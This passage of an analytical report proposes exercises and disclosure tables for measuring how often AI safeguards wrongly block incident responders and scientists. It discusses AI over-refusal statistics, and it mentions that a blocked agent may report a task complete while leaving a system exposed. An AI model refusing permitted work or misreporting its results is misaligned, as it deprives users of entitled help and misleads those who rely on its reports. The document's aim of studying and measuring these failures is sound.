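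Facebook nevertheless concluded in its account that the hardening was worthwhile, because much better security every day justified a slower recovery from an outage like this one. A rough calculation makes that plausible. If the hardening lengthens a once-in-ten-years outage by two hours, it adds an average of 12 minutes of downtime a year. Preventing one serious break-in could easily justify that much extra downtime, even for a company of Facebook's size. But Facebook could only guess at how many break-ins the hardening had prevented.

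Facebook's judgement is also more credible than the same judgement would be from an AI company defending its safeguards. Facebook lost advertising revenue for every extra minute its engineers took to reach the routers, so it had a strong reason to weigh the delay properly. An AI company has less reason to do so, because when its model refuses to help a hospital during a breach, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm.

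The company might be able to shorten the delay while keeping the hardening. Some of the delay may have come from security checks that the company needs, and some from people working out an unfamiliar procedure. Practice can reduce the second part without making a break-in any easier. Finding out which part was larger would require a record of how long each step took.

### The American government's exercise method

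Unlike Google and Meta, which can deliberately break their own systems, a county can't start a real fire to test its evacuation plan. American public agencies use a common method, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), to design, run and evaluate exercises. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *HSEEP FAQs* describes HSEEP's purpose as building self-sustaining exercise programmes with shared methods and terms.

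*HSEEP 101* divides the method's seven types of exercise into two groups. Discussion-based exercises (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) familiarise people with plans or help them write new ones. In operations-based exercises, people carry out the plans. A drill tests one task, a functional exercise tests how teams coordinate, and a full-scale exercise sends people and equipment into the field.

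Organisers first set objectives that an observer can check, such as opening a clinic within four hours of an order. They then write a master scenario events list. NACCHO, the association of American local health departments, defines this as a timeline of expected actions and scripted events. Controllers give players the scripted events, called "injects", at the planned times. Only controllers and evaluators get the handbook with details of the scenario. Players get a page or two about safety and the schedule. Evaluators also have guides that list the tasks to look for.

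Part of such a list might look like this invented example, in which a county has to hand out antibiotics:

| Time | What the players are told | Expected action | What the evaluator notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A laboratory has confirmed anthrax | Request antibiotics from the warehouse | Time of the request |
| 09:20 | The doctor who must sign the order isn't answering | Call the deputy | Who they call, and when they get an answer |
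| 10:30 | The warehouse won't release the drugs without a form | Find and send the form | Whether anyone knows where it is |

Writing down the expected actions before a drill lets evaluators record the ones nobody takes. If nobody calls the deputy, for example, the evaluator can mark the call as not made and note the time. Incident reports often miss these failures because people mostly write down what they did.

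The list can also hide a delay. NACCHO says it ensures that the events needed to meet all the exercise's objectives take place. If the players are still looking for a signature at 10:15, a controller may give them one, because 200 volunteers are waiting to practise handing out pills. That is sensible, but the clinic's opening time is then a poor guide to how long the county would take in a real emergency. The evaluators would need to record that the players were stuck for at least 55 minutes and moved on only because a controller gave them the signature.

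After a public emergency exercise, the organisers write a report on what went well and badly, with an improvement plan that gives each corrective action an owner and a deadline. Robinson and colleagues at Google similarly write that an exercise is "merely entertainment" if nobody implements its lessons.

Robinson and colleagues also suggest a way to make tabletop exercises more realistic. In a typical one-hour session, players make about 10 to 20 decisions that change the story. If a player decides to hand a problem to the forensics team, they want the player to contact that team instead of just saying so. This takes little more effort than a discussion, and it could reveal a wrong phone number that a discussion would miss.

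### Exercises about AI

Public exercises on AI have mostly treated it as the source of the danger. In January 2025, for example, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, ran a tabletop exercise on threats from AI. Such exercises can help officials work out who would be in charge in an AI-related emergency, but they don't test whether the responders' AI tools would work.

There seems to be no public account of a 2026 exercise in which AI tools refused responders' requests, even after the Hugging Face breach in July. Companies may have run such exercises privately, and security teams have reason not to publicize their weaknesses.

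An ordinary tabletop exercise probably wouldn't reveal the problem. A player would say "we'd have the model analyse the logs", the facilitator would agree, and the exercise would continue. Hugging Face's team might well have said the same in June. To find out whether the model would analyse them, somebody has to send realistic logs to the real model.

Organisers can also cause a refusal deliberately to see how people cope. Engineers already use fault injection, in which software delays a chosen share of requests or answers them with an error. Robinson and colleagues give the example of Envoy, a widely used program that passes traffic between services. Similar software could return a refusal in place of a model's answer. This would test how the team responds to a block, but not how likely the provider is to block the team's requests.

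### What a few drills can establish

One drill is enough to find a fault that occurs every time. For example, if the only copy of a safe's combination is stored in the system that has failed, anyone who hasn't memorized it will be locked out in every drill. Drills are much weaker evidence about intermittent faults. If an approver is unreachable one time in five, a single drill has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and five drills on separate occasions have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

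Failure rates are even harder to estimate from a few drills. An organisation with a true failure rate of 26% would still pass ten annual drills in a row about one time in twenty. If three out of five teams fail, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The first drill will reveal an AI classifier that always blocks a particular malware sample, but probably not a model that refuses one log in fifty.

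People also behave differently when they expect a test. They may reread the manual the night before or stay near the phone, so Google's red teams, which simulate attacks on the company, usually warn only senior leaders. DiRT is less secretive, and Krishnan sees an advantage in having the right people available at a moment's notice during the event. This makes the tests safer, but recovery is probably also faster than it would be on an ordinary Sunday. An AI company that knew the date of a customer's drill might likewise put extra staff on its support desk.

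A drill also changes the people who take part. Attendance at Google's emergency conference call rose from one person to more than 100, presumably in part because of the first exercise. That is a good reason to hold drills, but the second result came from people who had practised, so it would be a poor guide to how a hospital that had never held a drill would perform.

Organisers can only rehearse what they think of. Google had been simulating disasters for six years when Hurricane Sandy hit the American east coast in October 2012, and Krishnan later told Network Computing that the storm "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

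## How to design an exercise for AI safeguards

After the Hugging Face breach, several security specialists urged organisations to rehearse for an AI refusal before one happened in a real attack. The most specific advice came from LaPorte, a former Gartner analyst, in *Your Incident Response Plan Has a Dependency You Never Approved*. He recommends a tabletop exercise in which the team analyses a real malicious payload with its standard tools. If a tool refuses, the team has found the gap before an attack exposes it. He also wants managers to decide in advance which attack material may leave the organisation, so that a tired analyst doesn't have to decide at two in the morning.

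Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, has little faith in exemptions from a provider's safeguards: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." His criticism is fair for a team that applies for an exemption during an attack, but less so for one that enrolled months earlier. Teams with a local model can also keep using hosted ones. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia, who teaches a course on running models locally, still advises investigators to use commercial models where those suit the job better.

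Lee's rule depends on what counts as "tested". A SANS Institute readiness page lists nine questions whose answers a security team should be able to "put a clock on". One is whether the team could switch to a model it controls without going through procurement, but the page gives no target time for the switch. It also reports that Hugging Face hadn't yet checked its fallback model for hidden behaviour, so by the institute's standard, the fallback that worked in July was not fully tested.

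LaPorte's tabletop would show that a tool can refuse, but not how often it refuses, how much time the team loses, whether another arrangement would do better, or whether that arrangement would also help attackers. No published exercise seems to measure all of these. The design below is a new synthesis that takes timed events from public emergency exercises and scoring methods from recent benchmarks.

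### The decision, the deadline and the material

Organisers should start with the decision the results will inform, because it determines what they need to compare. A hospital might be deciding whether to join a verified-access programme or pay for a model of its own. An AI company might be deciding whether to change a classifier for one group of customers. Either should write down beforehand what result would change its choice, such as "enrol if teams finish at least five more of the 40 tasks on time". Otherwise, almost any result will seem to support the option that decision-makers already preferred.

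People who have handled similar incidents should set a deadline for each task before anyone attempts it, based on how soon the harm could occur. For example, a 30-minute deadline for listing stolen passwords makes sense only if the intruder could plausibly use them within that time.

The best tasks come from an organisation's own past incidents, and public collections can fill the gaps. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) presents system logs from over 50 investigations, including harmless activity that an investigator has to recognise as harmless. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) has 25 scenarios with 229 questions. Using these collections saves weeks of writing answer keys, but public tasks may be in a model's training data, so organisers should at least alter them.

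LaPorte warns against cleaned-up samples, and he is right that a safeguard may accept a tidy log and block the real one. But a hospital can't send working passwords and patients' names to an AI company for an exercise. Organisers can replace those with invented ones in the same format and leave the attack commands unchanged. The files should stay on machines that have no route to the hospital's network and whose only outside connection is to the AI services in the exercise. Nobody should run the malware, and one named person should account for every copy afterwards.

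The players should be the people who would be on duty, including someone from the night shift. They should write to the model as they would in a real incident and avoid mentioning the exercise. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) found that models can answer security requests differently when the user adds a short explanation, such as being on a security team or running a benchmark. They tested four explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of the safe requests without an explanation and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. A player who types "this is only a drill" could therefore change the refusal rate the organisers want to measure.

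### The production system and its complications

Players should use the AI services they would use in a real emergency, with every safeguard on. Of the 5,614 refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from closed models, 5,586 (99.5%) came from provider filters and fallback, so a test of the models' trained refusals alone would have missed nearly all of them.

Testing account flags takes some preparation, because a new account has no history for the provider's systems to judge and the hospital's real account is too important to risk. Organisers could open duplicate accounts several weeks before the exercise and do ordinary work on them. They should tell one contact at the provider about the plan, so that person can lift a flag that causes trouble, but the support desk needn't know the date.

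The organisers' software should record which model wrote each answer. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) kept such a record while running AI coding agents on 89 tasks. The older Opus 4.8 wrote at least one answer in 27.6% of the 801 runs of Claude Fable 5, and the agent did not detect the switch.

During the exercise, controllers introduce complications at planned times. To simulate a surge, they report a second serious incident, which doubles the number of requests and may trigger usage limits. The SANS Institute asks whether teams have rehearsed two such incidents in the same week. Later, the manager who can authorise sending attack material outside the organisation stops answering the phone. Every team should get these events at the same minute so that no team has an advantage.

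A flagged account is harder to stage. The contact at the provider could place a real flag on a duplicate account, and the team would have to get it lifted. If the provider won't do this, software can imitate the message. The support desk would then find no flag to lift, so the exercise could measure only how long the team takes to reach the right person. This block doesn't count towards the provider's false-block rate, because the organisers cause it. It also disrupts every task that follows, so it should come in a separate session at the end.

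The exercise also needs a stopping rule. Controllers should end it at once if a real emergency begins or if attack material gets out of the isolated machines. They shouldn't end it just because they have found a block. If a team stopped after meeting its first block on its fourth task, it would report that 25% of tasks had blocks, whether the true rate was 5% or 40%. If a team hasn't finished a task by some fixed time after the deadline, controllers can give it the answer and mark the task as unfinished.

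### What to compare

A team can miss a deadline because of a safeguard, a weak model or a hard task. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned about 82% of the available partial credit but fully solved only 8 of the 25 scenarios. Teams will therefore fail some tasks with any model, so organisers need a baseline to compare those failures with.

The most informative comparison is between the public model and the same model under verified access, because only the safeguards differ. If verified users also get a stronger model, the comparison mixes the effect of the safeguards with the effect of the stronger model.

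A third arm uses a locally run model. This changes both the model and its safeguards, so it can't show which of them caused a difference, but it matches a choice that organisations face. Local models may do better than their reputation suggests. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested succeeded on 62% to 68% of safe requests, more than any closed model, mainly because they rarely refused. But the researchers ran these models through a commercial hosting service rather than locally. A hospital should test the version it could afford, which for a small team probably means rented capacity.

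It is also worth having a team work without AI, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a model that keeps refusing is better than no model. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* quotes Lee comparing older forensic methods to a bicycle and AI-assisted work to an electric one. Hugging Face rebuilt timelines in about a day that would once have taken three or four.

A team can't do the same task twice, because it would remember the answer. Four teams can solve this by rotating:

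| Session | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | Verified | Local | By hand |
| 2 | Verified | Local | By hand | Public |
| 3 | Local | By hand | Public | Verified |
| 4 | By hand | Public | Verified | Local |

All four teams work on the same tasks in a session, and each session has new tasks. By the end, the teams have together done every task in all four arms, and each team has worked in each arm once. An unusually good team therefore improves the results of all four arms equally.

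The teams will word their requests differently, which makes blocks harder to compare. After the exercise, organisers can resend each saved request to every model several times. Repetition matters because safeguards are inconsistent. Davidovich and colleagues found that OpenAI's service stopped some attempts at a task and let identical ones proceed. In 25 of the 43 runs it flagged, an automatic retry restarted the work.

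### The matched misuse set

If verified access produces fewer blocks, the provider may be recognising legitimate users better, or it may just be catching less misuse. A matched misuse set, made up of requests that resemble the legitimate ones but that the model should refuse, helps to tell these apart.

In cybersecurity, safe and risky requests can start from the same material. Saebo and colleagues took 430 software weaknesses and wrote three requests for each: one to find and explain the weakness, one to demonstrate it, and one to build a working attack. Three experts rated how close each demonstration would bring someone to an attack. The researchers counted the explanations and the lower-rated demonstrations as safe and the rest as risky.

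Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. A breach investigator needs explanations more than demonstrations, so it matters a lot which safe requests a model refuses. GPT-6 Astra refused 28% of the safe requests, including all 157 demonstrations but only five of the 430 explanations. Opus 5.5 refused 62%, or roughly 366 requests. At most 157 of those were demonstrations, so it must have refused at least 209 or so of the explanations, which is nearly half.

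When two of the experts rated the same demonstration, they agreed 82.4% of the time on which side of the threshold it fell. Organisers should therefore settle the labels before anyone sees results, and check whether a stricter or looser threshold would change the conclusion.

An outside evaluator should hold the misuse set, and the hospital should neither write nor keep it. The evaluator should get the provider's written consent before using the set, because the requests would otherwise breach the terms of service. The same evaluators should score the answers to the misuse set and the legitimate tasks, mixed together and with no sign of which model wrote each one. They can publish totals and broad categories, but they should give the requests themselves and any wording that got past a safeguard only to the provider, in private.

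Saebo and colleagues combine the two results in one number:

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1.

A model that answers everything scores 0, as does one that refuses everything, and a perfect model scores 1. But very different models can get nearly the same score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.555 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.554, although Opus 4.8 answered more requests of both kinds. An exercise should therefore report separately the share of each kind that a model answers.

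To test how well the safeguards detect a stolen login, an evaluator could, with the provider's agreement, use a player's login from an unfamiliar computer and record how long it takes anyone to notice. The exercise needs this separate test because no set of requests can show whether a thief would be caught.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| False-block rate per request | Blocked legitimate requests divided by all legitimate requests |
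| False-block rate per task | Tasks with at least one false block divided by all tasks |
| Time to first usable answer | From the first request on a task until any source gives an answer that evaluators accept |
| Time to an approved exception | From asking the provider until the wider access works |
| Tasks finished by the deadline | Tasks whose result matches the answer key in time |
| Unnoticed blocks | Blocks in the software's record that no player reported |

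Evaluators should count refusals separately from fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over. Saebo and colleagues stopped a run as soon as fallback began and recorded a refusal, which suits a test of safeguards. In an exercise, the team should continue after a fallback, because the weaker model may still complete the task.

Models that refuse equally often can delay a team by very different amounts. GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in 863 of its 865 refusals, whereas Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens on average before it refused. A team could lose a few seconds to a refusal from GPT-6 Astra and many minutes to one from Opus 4.8. Evaluators should report the median time to a usable answer and the number of tasks that never get one, because an average would require them to invent a time for those tasks.

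Players press a key whenever they think a safeguard has intervened, and evaluators compare these marks with the software's record to find blocks the players missed. Marks with no matching block show when a team blamed a safeguard for an ordinary mistake. Finding missed blocks matters even more if an AI agent does the work because, as Campbell and colleagues warn, a blocked agent may leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is complete.

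### How many tasks are enough

A safeguard that blocks one line of an attack log will often block the others for the same reason, so fifty lines from one log are not fifty independent tests. In 9,612 runs of their twelve systems, Davidovich and colleagues recorded 98 (about 1%) in which a provider's safeguards openly flagged the work. All 98 came from 16 of the 89 tasks (18%). Running those 16 tasks another hundred times would add little evidence about how many other kinds of work the safeguards block.

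A standard formula shows how much information clustering removes:

effective number of requests = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of requests, m is the number per task, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 600 requests, 15 per task and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number is about 115. Organisers seldom know ρ in advance, so it is simpler and safer to treat the task as the unit.

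If a safeguard blocks none of n independent tasks, its true block rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the rule of three). For 60 tasks, that is about 5%. Repeating 20 tasks three times does not give 60 independent tasks.

The usual formula for a margin of error fails here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no blocks, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small AI tests and found that even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate.

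Comparing the public model with verified access task by task gets more information from a small exercise. Only the tasks that teams finish on time with one but not the other help to choose between them. If verified access makes no difference, those tasks should split about evenly between the two.

### An invented example: ransomware at a hospital

All the figures in this example are invented. In the scenario, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, has disabled a hospital's patient records at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The wards have printed medication lists that will be out of date by noon. The hospital and three of its neighbours each send a team of three to the exercise. Over four half-day sessions, the teams attempt 40 tasks, such as listing the accounts the intruder used, checking which backups are clean, and working out what the attackers' scripts did.

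The hospitals want to know whether to enrol in verified access, rent capacity for a local model, or do both. They decide before the exercise that either option must let teams finish at least five more tasks on time than they can with the public model.

| Invented results | Public | Verified | Local | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 600 | 580 | 640 | – |
| False blocks | 30 (5%) | 6 (1%) | 0 | – |
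| Tasks with a false block, of 40 | 12 (30%) | 3 (7.5%) | 0 | – |
| Blocks nobody noticed | 5 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Median time to first usable answer | 14 minutes | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Tasks finished by the deadline, of 40 | 24 | 33 | 29 | 17 |
| Misuse requests answered, of 40 | 1 | 3 | 36 | – |

The public model blocked only 5% of requests, but those blocks affected 30% of the tasks (Wilson interval about 18% to 45%). The local model blocked nothing, though by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 7.5%.

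The teams finished nine more tasks with verified access than with the public model. They finished 11 tasks only with verified access and two only with the public model. If access made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the same team does every task in a session, so a team performing poorly that day can affect several results.

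The blocks probably caused most of the gap. With the public model, the teams finished 21 of the 28 tasks without a block (75%) but only 3 of the 12 tasks with a block. Teams working by hand finished 5 of those 12, about the same proportion as for the other 28, so the blocked tasks weren't unusually hard. If the teams using the model had finished 75% of the blocked tasks, they would have completed six more.

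Teams finished five more tasks with the local model than with the public model, which just meets the hospitals' target. But they finished 12 tasks only with the local model and seven only with the public model, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The local model looks more useful as a fallback, since teams finished nine of the 12 blocked tasks with it. The hospitals thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, so they should check it by sending the saved requests from those tasks to the local model again.

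One of the unnoticed blocks mattered more than the percentages show. The public model's interface returned an empty answer about a server. The team took this to mean the model had found nothing wrong, and they reconnected an infected machine. The hospitals can fix this problem by changing their software, whichever model they choose.

In a fifth session, the provider's contact flagged all four teams' accounts. Two teams regained access, one after 2 hours 50 minutes and the other after 3 hours 35 minutes. The other two were still waiting after four hours. The longest task deadline was one hour, so an exception would have come too late for every task.

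The hospitals should enrol in verified access now and rent a local model as a second route, mainly for reading attackers' scripts. The local model answered 36 of the 40 misuse requests, so the hospitals should restrict it to the response teams and log their requests. The misuse results can't show whether verified access is riskier than public access, because the difference between one and three answers out of 40 is too small. The provider would need to test several hundred misuse requests to find out. The refusal-quality score would have been a poor guide to the decision, because it is slightly higher for the public model (0.925 against 0.915 for verified access), although teams finished nine more tasks with verified access.

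### How an outbreak exercise would differ

An exercise for a public-health laboratory investigating an unfamiliar disease could use the same arms and most of the same measures. The tasks might include comparing samples from different patients, assessing a diagnostic test and summarising research on treatments. Some deadlines would be days away, so an exception that takes two working days to obtain could still be useful.

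The misuse set would need much more care. The worst misuse of a biology answer could kill far more people than the worst misuse of a log analysis, so a small increase in the misuse that safeguards miss could outweigh the benefit of finishing many legitimate tasks. A specialist biosecurity organisation should write and hold the set, and the laboratory's staff should never see it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) set a good precedent by publishing only two of its 107 tasks.

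Results from one benchmark show why a biology exercise needs hazards that aren't obvious from the wording. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented ones that conceal a danger, often in an attached data file. Most of the 16 systems tested refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones (r = 0.91), which suggests that the safeguards were reacting to alarming vocabulary. A safeguard that works this way would look much better than it is if the misuse set contained only openly dangerous requests.

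The scoring would also need more than two categories. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models protein-design requests in matched sets of three that differed only in how risky the protein was. For the riskiest proteins, nine of 18 leading models often gave some help along with warnings, which a count of refusals wouldn't show. An evaluator in an outbreak exercise should therefore record whether the scientist could use the answer and, separately, whether it revealed anything dangerous.

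Experts may disagree about the right answer more often in biology than in cybersecurity. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, describes the boundary between dangerous and beneficial knowledge as exceptionally narrow. The right level of caution also depends on who can use the system, so Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that a good model should accept every routine task. The organisers could put disputed requests in a separate group and leave them out of both error rates.

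### Objections

Players in an exercise know that no patient will die if they're slow, so they probably work more calmly than they would in a real attack, though they may also try less hard. The measured times are therefore only a rough guide to a real emergency. The block rates should be more realistic, because the provider's classifiers receive the same kind of material either way. Choosing the wrong tasks is a bigger danger, because organisers who pick the 40 most alarming ones will get a high block rate that doesn't represent a typical incident. They can avoid this by listing what responders did in past incidents and drawing tasks from the list at random.

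The full design takes twelve people five half-days, or 30 working days in total, plus the time needed to write the tasks and score the answers. Few hospitals could spare that much staff time alone, which is a good reason to share the exercise across a region. A small clinic could get part of the benefit in an afternoon by sending 20 requests from old incidents to the model it relies on. If each request comes from a different task and none is blocked, the true rate of blocking could still be 15%, but a test this size would very likely reveal a safeguard that blocks most of the clinic's security work.

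Some preparation for an exercise is welcome, because a hospital that enrols in verified access the week before will still be enrolled when a real attack comes. But it is a problem if players learn the answers or the provider relaxes its safeguards for the accounts in the exercise. Organisers can keep the tasks private and replace some of them each year. They can also hold back a few tasks and later send them from an ordinary account that the provider doesn't know about. If that account is blocked much more often than the exercise accounts were, the exercise results were probably too favourable.

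## How AI companies could report the cost of false blocks

A group of hospitals can run an exercise to learn how one provider's safeguards treat their staff. The provider has records of every customer's requests and could tell all of them much more. No law seems to require providers to share this information, and the figures companies publish voluntarily often leave out the classifiers that do most of the blocking.

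### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to produce similar documents for models that could pose systemic risks. Anthropic's single compliance framework for both describes how the company assesses and reduces those risks. Both sets of rules treat safeguards as a way to reduce risk, and neither seems to cover how much legitimate work they stop. The EU code lists limited access for vetted users among the possible safeguards, but it doesn't cover how long vetting takes.

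Under American state law, blocking an incident responder almost certainly doesn't count as a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. These three cover harm from stolen models, models that escape control, and catastrophic misuse, so they would not cover a refusal that let a breach spread, however bad the damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their own developer. Arnold and Llerena doubt that these laws required OpenAI to report even its own part in the Hugging Face breach.

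The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include incidents and malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to someone's death or to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If patients died after a model refused to read a hospital's attack log, a lawyer could argue that the refusal indirectly caused their deaths. But a classifier that blocks a log as designed hasn't obviously malfunctioned, and it would be hard to show that an answer would have saved the patients. Hugging Face's delay caused no known injury or disruption on that scale, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

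### What companies publish in system cards

A system card is a report on a model's tests, usually published at launch. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results for requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the developer interface, the model gave some harmful help on 5.33% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In the chat app, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions, it gave some harmful help on 0.47% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. This is a good way to report because it shows both kinds of error for the same system and the same policy areas. However, Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production.

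Over-refusal rates that leave out the classifiers can greatly understate how often a product blocks legitimate users. In its card for the original Fable 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal", and its later figures put them at 0.01% through the developer interface and 0.59% in the app. Yet the company launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked. The card's figures can still be correct, but a biologist who read only the card would have badly misjudged what the product could do.

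Another part of the Fable 5.1 card tests the classifiers on defensive security work, including incident response. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. This is close to the figure an incident responder needs. But the language model judged sessions only by their text, and a log full of working exploit code might not have looked purely defensive, so the test may have left out the sessions most like Hugging Face's.

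A reader can also be misled by combining figures from the card that describe different setups. Fable 5.1 refused about 0.3% of harmless requests without its classifiers, and that rate would be higher with them on. Outside testers, however, attacked the model with the classifiers running. One firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and the attacker got useful information on only two (1%), both dual-use. If a persistent attacker got almost nothing from 100 dual-use questions, a professional with a good reason to ask them probably wouldn't get much either.

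OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the newer model does better on harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. To judge whether this helps them, security teams would need to know both rates, what kinds of requests were tested, and whether OpenAI's filters were running. The filters matter most, since they caused nearly all the closed-model refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave "unjustified refusals" only as a change from the previous model. An increase of three percentage points would be alarming if the earlier rate was 1%, but much less so if it was 30%.

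### Europe's rule for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish something similar. Their reports on content moderation must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. They must also state how many complaints they received, how often they reversed a decision, and the median time they took to decide. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language, presumably because a filter that works well in German may work badly in Maltese. The Act was written for content that people post, so it probably doesn't cover a model's refusal to answer a question.

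The reports have been less useful than the Act's wording suggests, partly because it doesn't say how to calculate an error rate. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 8,000 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 0.8% of removals or 40% of appeals. The true rate might be 10%, because most people never appeal. The European Commission later introduced standard templates to make the reports easier to compare, and platforms began collecting data for them in July 2025.

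A related EU database, in which platforms record each moderation decision, has also had problems. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared 353 million records from eight social media platforms with the platforms' own reports and found many inconsistencies. This comparison was possible only because the platforms had to publish both, which is a fair argument for disclosure even when it is imperfect.

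If AI companies publish only a false-block rate, even an accurate one, they leave out how much harm each block does. When Facebook's filter removed evacuation notices during California's wildfires, such a rate would have counted each notice the same as a wrongly removed holiday photo.

### Turning counts into cost

To estimate the cost, a company can separate routine requests from those made under crisis conditions. For each kind, let s be its share of all legitimate requests, f its false-block rate, and L the average loss per false block. The average loss per legitimate request is then

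s₁f₁L₁ + s₂f₂L₂,

where 1 stands for routine use and 2 for crisis use.

In this invented example, crisis requests are 0.1% of traffic. The safeguards block 20% of them, and each blocked user loses 60 minutes. They also block 0.5% of routine requests, and each of those users loses two minutes.

| Per 1,000,000 legitimate requests | Routine | Crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
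| False-block rate | 0.5% | 20% | 0.52% |
| False blocks | 4,995 | 200 | 5,195 |
| Minutes lost per block | 2 | 60 | 4.2 |
| Hours lost | 166.5 | 200 | 366.5 |

Crisis requests account for about 4% of the false blocks but 55% of the lost time. The overall false-block rate of 0.52% would hardly change if the company stopped blocking crisis requests.

A company that reports only the overall rate therefore has a reason to focus on the routine rate, even though halving the crisis rate would save users more time. Halving the routine rate would lower the overall rate to 0.27% and save users about 83 hours. Halving the crisis rate would save them 100 hours but lower the overall rate only to 0.51%.

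The result depends on how the company counts blocks. If the 200 crisis blocks come from only 20 investigations, with ten blocks in each, and each investigation is delayed by one hour in total, the crisis loss is 20 hours instead of 200, or about 11% of all lost time. Blocks in an emergency probably do cluster this way, so for crisis use it is safer to count tasks and measure each task's delay once. The result also depends on the crisis share of traffic. If that share were 0.05%, with everything else as in the table, crisis use would account for about 38% of the lost time.

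A minute lost in a crisis also does more harm than a routine one. If it does ten times as much, the crisis share of the total harm rises from 55% to 92%. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and a hospital and a bank would choose different ones. A company should therefore publish the minutes lost and let its customers apply their own weights.

The formula doesn't capture false blocks that nobody notices. Their recorded delay would be zero minutes, which would make them look like the least harmful kind, so the company should count them separately.

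Companies already have some of the data for this calculation. The Fable 5.1 card shows that Anthropic can sort sampled traffic by type of task. Records from verified organisations would give a better estimate of the false-block rate in emergencies, because companies know who those users are. A company can't measure the delay from its own logs if the user finishes the job with another company's model, so it has to get that figure from exercises and customers.

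### A one-page table

A company could put the main figures on one page of each system card. All the entries below are invented.

| What the company reports | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| False blocks, incident responders analysing attacks | 9% of tasks (45 of 500) |
| False blocks, clinicians asking about patient care | 0.8% of tasks (16 of 2,000) |
| False blocks, programmers maintaining software | 0.6% of tasks (30 of 5,000) |
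| Result of an outside exercise | 26 of 40 tasks finished on time with public access, 33 with verified access |
| Time to an exception | Median 5 hours on weekdays, 31 hours at weekends |
| Appeals | 1,200 decided, 420 upheld, median 3 days |
| Missed misuse at the same settings | 4 of 400 attempts by outside testers |
| Changes since the last release | New cybersecurity classifier on 4 October; the rate for incident responders was 14% |

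Including the denominators lets readers judge how precise the figures are. With 45 blocks in 500 tasks, the true rate for incident responders is probably between 7% and 12%.

The table should include false blocks that the classifier was designed to make. Otherwise a company could lower its reported rate of false blocks by declaring more subjects off limits.

All the figures, including the row for missed misuse, should come from the product as customers use it, with every classifier on. Otherwise, a company could report its lowest false-block rate from one setup alongside its strongest protection from another, even though no customer gets both.

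Appeals are probably the easiest row to fill in. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's directions for reporting a mistaken block: a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down in its apps, and an appeal form for developers. A thumbs-down with no explanation is weak evidence, so the company should count decided appeals separately from thumbs-down ratings. The median time to decide an appeal shows whether the process is fast enough to help in an emergency.

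The row for changes would let customers check companies' promises. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic expected mistaken fallbacks to decline as testing continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company has since announced several large percentage reductions, but customers can't work out the current rate for their own kind of work, so they might not know whether to try the model again after an early refusal.

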